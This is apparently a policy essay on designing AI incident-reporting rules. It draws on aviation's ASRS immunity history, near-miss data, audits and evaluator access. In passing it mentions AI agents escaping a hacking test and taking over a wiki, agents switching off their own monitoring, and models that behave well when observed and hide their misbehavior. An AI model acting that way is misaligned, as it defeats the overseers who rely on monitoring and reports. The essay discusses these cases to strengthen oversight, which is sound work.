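Requiring a person to approve every decision is another kind of strictness, and it can make outcomes worse. Woods argues that a human and a machine together are sometimes less safe than either alone, and the radiologists who saw an AI's estimates became no more accurate on average. An audit of past decisions can find errors without letting a less accurate person overrule the machine.

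The case for allowing imperfect machines is weakest where one failure could be catastrophic. A city can learn from a robotaxi's first crash and prevent later ones, but those lessons come too late if an AI system's first serious failure could kill thousands of people. There may also be no human error rate to compare with, and years without such a failure would be weak evidence of safety. In these cases, it makes sense to demand a very low chance of failure before use as well as close inspection afterward.

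## Which reporting rules catch more failures without rewarding concealment?

The first people to learn of a failure often have reasons not to report it. US aviation has tried to address this for half a century by sparing pilots some penalties if they report their own mistakes. The reports have revealed many hazards, but it is less certain that pilots filed them because of the leniency. AI will also need rules that don't rely on anyone coming forward, because some AI failures have no human witness and developers that don't look for failures have none to report.

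### What happens to a pilot's report

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates US aviation and can fine pilots or suspend their licenses. It also pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which collects accounts of mistakes and hazards from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and anyone else. The space agency NASA runs the system. Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction, climbs to the wrong altitude and passes close to another plane. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes what happens if the pilot reports it:

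1. The pilot sends NASA an account of the event, with a name and contact details on a separate strip.
2. NASA checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If it does, NASA forwards it, with the name attached, to the FAA and either the Justice Department or the federal accident investigators.
3. Otherwise, NASA staff study the report and can call the pilot for more detail.
4. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it as proof of filing, without keeping a copy.
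5. NASA deletes anything else that could identify the pilot or other people in the report.
6. NASA alerts the FAA to urgent hazards and uses the reports to publish safety findings.

Pilots who report also get limited immunity, a promise that someone who reports an unintended error will escape some or all penalties for it. The FAA cannot use the report itself to punish the pilot. If it learns of the violation in another way, such as from a controller, it can still record a violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if all of the following are true:

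- The violation was unintentional.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that they sent the report within 10 days.

A recorded violation still rules out another waiver for five years. The waiver therefore covers occasional slips but not repeated ones, and it gives no protection after an accident.

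### Did immunity produce the reports?

Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, compares two ways to report the same near collision. A pilot who reports it to the FAA's own near-miss system can be punished based on that report, whereas a pilot who reports it to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) may get immunity. Tamuz argues that using the same data for discipline and for learning discourages people from disclosing mistakes. The history of near-miss reporting is consistent with this but does not isolate the effect of immunity.

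The FAA first offered immunity for near-miss reports in January 1968. Its *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968) explained that many incidents might be going unreported because people feared enforcement. The policy ended on December 31, 1971 (FAA, *Near Midair Collision Reporting*, 1972). According to Eisenbraun's *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1980), reports then "fell dramatically" and the FAA abandoned the program.

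This evidence is weaker than it looks. Eisenbraun relied on congressional testimony from supporters of immunity and gave no figures. Eisenbraun also wrote that the FAA revoked immunity after about a year, but the FAA's own notices show that it lasted four years. The FAA canceled its reporting form on the day immunity ended, which could have reduced reporting by itself.

Britain had a similar dispute with even less data. In Hansard (1971), the record of the UK Parliament, a minister said there was no evidence that the possibility of discipline deterred pilots from reporting near misses. Another member replied that controllers had said it did. The minister's answer was not very reassuring, because unreported near misses leave little evidence.

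In 1975, the FAA tried again with a program that it ran itself and that waived many penalties. Reynard, then director of ASRS, recalls in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that people in aviation distrusted the program because the agency collecting the reports could also punish them. NASA took over in April 1976, and Eisenbraun says reports rose about tenfold. Both versions offered a waiver, so the waiver cannot explain the increase if the FAA's version is the right comparison. NASA's neutrality probably explains much of it, but pilots' and controllers' organizations had also agreed to encourage their members to report.

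The original waiver protected everyone involved in a reported incident. FAA administrator Langhorne Bond wanted to abolish it, complaining that it had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in two years, while the agency had completed 324. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have broken a rule. After protests, the FAA compromised in July 1979 by limiting the waiver to people who filed their own report and had no previous violation.

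Reports to ASRS rose after the change, from about 5,500 a year to an average of roughly 17,500, a figure implied by Reynard's total of 297,000 reports over 19 years. However, air traffic was growing, and the new rule gave each person in an incident a reason to file separately, so the increase could hide a drop in some kinds of report.

Reynard concluded that a reporting system might succeed without waiving penalties, but only if it banned using the reports for punishment. This conclusion fits the history better than the claim that immunity alone made ASRS work. Fear of punishment very likely suppresses some reports, but nobody ran a comparison in which only the immunity changed.

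### Failures can disappear after someone reports them

An agency that receives reports can also have reasons to undercount them. In 1981, the FAA fired about three-quarters of its air traffic controllers after a strike, then cited falling near-miss reports as a sign that flying was still safe. A consumer group used a freedom of information request to get the raw reports from three of the FAA's nine regions and found many that were missing from the national database. Moore (1987) gives the FAA's corrected figures in *Aviation Safety*.

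| Year | Near misses first counted | Corrected count | Share missing at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 286 | 475 | 40% |
| 1984 | 299 | 589 | 49% |

The original figures showed a 5% rise between the two years, and the corrected figures showed a 24% rise. The FAA had been entering reports only after its inspectors investigated them, but it never investigated some, and others never reached headquarters. Starting in 1985, it logged each report when it arrived. An AI incident office could easily adopt the same rule. The consumer group's check would be harder to repeat in California, which exempts AI incident reports from public records requests.

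A neutral body avoids this conflict of interest but cannot order anyone to act. Tamuz describes how ASRS analysts noticed that skilled pilots were almost losing control in the turbulence behind Boeing 757s, even when they followed at the prescribed distance. The information did not reach the right people at the FAA, which took no corrective action until the turbulence had contributed to several accidents. A neutral body therefore needs a regulator that has to respond to its warnings.

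### Where aviation is a poor guide to AI

Pilots have an unusually strong interest in safety because they can die in a crash, while an AI developer's failures mostly hurt other people. A pilot also usually knows when two planes have nearly collided, but an AI agent may do something dangerous with nobody watching. Immunity gives the agent no reason to report itself.

Anonymity would also work less well for AI. ASRS deletes airlines' names, and readers cannot easily guess which airline a report concerns. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, so a detailed report might identify the developer without naming it. Removing the model's name would also make it harder to find out whether other copies of the model fail in the same way. The sample form in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) has fields for the model's name and version, its level of autonomy and its known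 safeguards, all of which an investigator would need. A reporting system for AI failures could hide the identity of the employee who made the report, but it should keep the model's identity.

Copying ASRS does not guarantee success, as the railroad industry's attempt shows. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, report that only 23 of 800 US railroad companies joined a confidential system that NASA also ran, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim expect similar difficulties with AI because developers compete intensely, AI causes harm in many industries at once, and AI workers have almost no unions to help run a reporting program. A close partnership between developers and their regulator could also give developers too much influence.

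Some of aviation's reporting rules could still be useful. Suppose a regulator waived fines for developers that promptly reported unintended failures, unless the failure had harmed somebody. The wiki takeover by OpenAI's agents might have qualified because it did little damage, but the intrusion into Hugging Face and the Cruise car's dragging of a pedestrian would not have. That seems about right, because a company should not be able to escape responsibility for an injury by reporting it.

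### Four design choices

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine US industries and identified seven design choices: the system's goal, who sends and receives reports, what type of incident they cover, how close an event must come to causing harm, whether reporting is compulsory, who knows the reporter's identity, and what happens after a report is made. They argue that one system rarely serves both learning and accountability, because learning requires candor and the threat of a penalty discourages it. The table shows four of the main tradeoffs.

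| Choice | Advantage of the first option | Advantage of the second option |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory or voluntary | Reaches companies that would prefer to keep quiet | Can bring in problems that no definition anticipated |
| Near misses or harm only | Reveals faults before they hurt anyone | Leaves fewer reports to investigate |
| Public or confidential | Lets outsiders check the record | Encourages people to be frank |
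| Regulator or neutral body | Can order a company to fix the fault | Gives reporters less to fear |

Mandatory reporting can reduce harm. Wei and Heim cite a study in which requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1%. But some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there used this loophole to avoid reporting breaches even when the thief had also taken the key. States that closed the loophole had 13.1% fewer complaints about data breaches.

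Near misses are far more common than incidents that cause harm. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm, so a rule limited to major harm would have excluded nearly all of them. Near-miss reports are better for finding faults than for ranking companies, because the number of reports is a poor measure of safety. Moore points out that the FAA accepted any event a pilot considered a near miss, whatever the distance between the planes, and that midair collisions in 1985 were at their second-lowest level in 20 years even though near-miss reports were rising.

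Confidentiality matters partly because of lawsuits. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. They also warn that companies afraid of litigation may deliberately keep fewer records. A reasonable compromise would be to protect the written report but let courts obtain the underlying logs, so that companies could not hide evidence by filing a report.

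### Would a lower threshold produce useful reports?

Several proposals would require reports of a narrow set of incidents and accept voluntary reports of a broader range. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes one by the Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit. Companies would have to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and threats involving chemical, biological or nuclear materials, but could choose whether to report near misses. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, proposed in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024) to also let the public report incidents and have an independent agency investigate serious ones.

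Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Bloomberg Government that sweeping mandates can backfire by producing information that isn't very useful, and that reports could invite lawsuits. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society replied that taking part would help a company show in court that it had acted responsibly. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues support incident reporting but also warn that broad or ambiguous requirements can discourage participation or overwhelm a system with poor data.

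Suppose an office can investigate 100 reports a year. Under a narrow rule it receives 20, of which 10 reveal a serious fault. Under a broad rule it receives 2,000, of which 60 reveal a serious fault. If it picks 100 at random, it will find about three of the serious ones, fewer than the 10 it finds under the narrow rule. But if a quick screening gets half of the serious reports into the 100 it investigates, it will find 30. Screening all 2,000 would take 500 hours at 15 minutes each, roughly the time NHTSA spends on a crash report. Thierer's objection is therefore a good reason to fund screening and keep the first report short, but not to ignore near misses.

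*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests adjusting the paperwork to the severity of the incident. Arnold and Llerena similarly propose a brief first notice, with a fuller account once the company has dealt with the problem. They would require companies to report events likely to change what officials know about the risks, for instance because they were unexpected or revealed a security failure.

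That is a sensible aim, but it is vague as a trigger for reporting. Wei and Heim describe carmakers exploiting unclear NHTSA requirements by denying that known problems were related to safety. Very precise definitions can exclude events that should be reported. Tamuz describes a near miss over LaGuardia Airport that controllers did not report because it did not technically count as an "operational error". The best mandatory triggers would probably be a short list of facts that a company can check without judging a model's intentions, such as whether an agent entered an outside system without permission or switched off its own monitoring. Companies could report other failures voluntarily, and the agency could use those reports to update the list.

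A voluntary channel alone would not be enough for near misses, since the railroads' experience suggests that many companies would not take part. CSET also found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that could not be compared.

### When a company would rather not look

A lower reporting threshold doesn't help with failures that a developer never finds. Arnold and Llerena point out that if a company must report only what its risk assessments reveal, and no rule sets a minimum for those assessments, it has a reason to do them badly or skip them. They favor regular reports on unreleased models, backed by minimum requirements. A fixed schedule also reduces the pressure to rush an assessment just before a release.

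Large developers in California already send the state regular summaries of their assessments of internal use, so the main thing missing is a minimum standard for monitoring. The standard could specify which internal systems a company must monitor, how many sessions people must review, and how long the company must keep its logs. A company that had monitored nothing could then be in violation even if it had no incidents to report. But a model may behave well during the required tests, so the rules should also cover monitoring of ordinary work.

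Employees can reveal failures that their company knows about and hides. ASRS protects people who report their own mistakes, whereas whistleblower protection covers people who report their employer's. It makes concealment riskier as more people learn of a failure. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials. If each of 100 employees independently had a 2% chance of telling a regulator, the chance that at least one would do so is:

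1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

If only five people knew, the chance would be about 10%. A company could therefore respond to whistleblower protection by telling fewer people about its failures, which would also leave fewer people able to fix them. Protection is most useful alongside a duty to keep records that inspectors can see.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that AI agents also file incident reports themselves, with filters to limit spurious ones. Agents could notice harm that their developer never sees, such as fraudulent requests from another company's agent. But a model that was hiding its own misbehavior could not be relied on to report it.

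### Inspecting before anything goes wrong

Random audits can measure how much a company's reports leave out. Aviation and medicine use similar checks. Tamuz notes that the FAA has used computers since the 1980s to detect planes flying too close together, and that some hospitals periodically review patients' charts for errors. These methods count errors more reliably than voluntary reports do, but reveal less about why the errors happened.

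Suppose an auditor reviews a random 1% of a developer's million agent sessions and finds 30 failures. The auditor can then estimate the total and the share that the company reported:

estimated failures = failures in the sample ÷ share of sessions sampled = 30 ÷ 0.01 = 3,000

recording rate = failures reported ÷ estimated failures

If the company had reported 300 of an estimated 3,000 failures, its recording rate would be 10%. A competitor that had reported 2,700 out of the same estimated total would have a rate of 90%. A regulator that counted reports would think the more honest company was nine times worse. Penalizing low recording rates instead would give both companies a reason to look harder for failures.

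With only 30 failures in the sample, the true total could be anywhere from about 2,000 to 4,300, but that range is narrow enough to tell these two companies apart. The auditor must choose the sample and be able to recognize a failure in the records. Random audits are poor at finding rare events, since a 1% sample has only a 1% chance of including a particular disastrous session.

Evaluators who work inside a laboratory can follow up suspicious signs instead of depending on a sample. How much the public learns from them depends on what they can see, what the developer can remove from their reports and whether it can stop publication. A veto matters even if the developer never uses it, because readers cannot know whether a more damaging report would have been published. Anthropic, for example, could have blocked publication of METR's review of its risk report.

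Evaluators with limited access may not see the place where a failure happens. An evaluator who could see only OpenAI's public products, for example, would have missed the agents' escape from the hacking test. A company with the right to remove confidential information could also remove a great deal, as Tesla's crash reports show. Developers could address this by letting evaluators state how much the company removed and whether the removals affected their conclusions.

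An evaluator that needs a company's permission to keep working has a reason to avoid offending it. Arnold and Llerena want officials to have investigative powers and think third-party auditors would be well placed to gather the facts after a serious incident. A law could go further by guaranteeing evaluators access before an incident occurs and letting someone other than the developer choose the evaluators.

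### What each rule could catch

The table matches these rules to the failures most likely to go unnoticed. The matches are judgments, since nobody has tested most of these rules on AI.

| Rule | Missed failures it could reach | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reports of specific events, with or without harm | Near misses and misbehavior inside a developer, if staff notice them | Failures nobody notices |
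| Protected reports to a neutral body | Near misses and mistakes that employees would otherwise hide | Failures with no human witness |
| Regular reports with minimum testing | Misbehavior inside a developer that has not been looking | Models that behave well when tested |
| Whistleblower protection | Failures that a company knows about and hides | Secrets that very few people know |
| Random audits | Fluent errors, routine misbehavior and some concealment by models | Rare events |
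| Evaluators inside laboratories | Misbehavior and concealment by models before release | Harm that appears only after release |

None of these rules would reliably catch a model that behaved well whenever it might be observed and left no independent record when it misbehaved. They would also miss most errors in work whose authors hide their use of AI. Even if a regulator waives the fine for admitting a mistake, readers may still trust the author less.

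Harms that are visible only across many cases would often go undetected too, because each report or audited session might look reasonable. Regulators could require companies to pool their data and compare results between groups, but for some decisions the necessary data does not exist. To learn whether its software had rejected good applicants, an employer would have to hire some of the rejected applicants at random and see how they performed.
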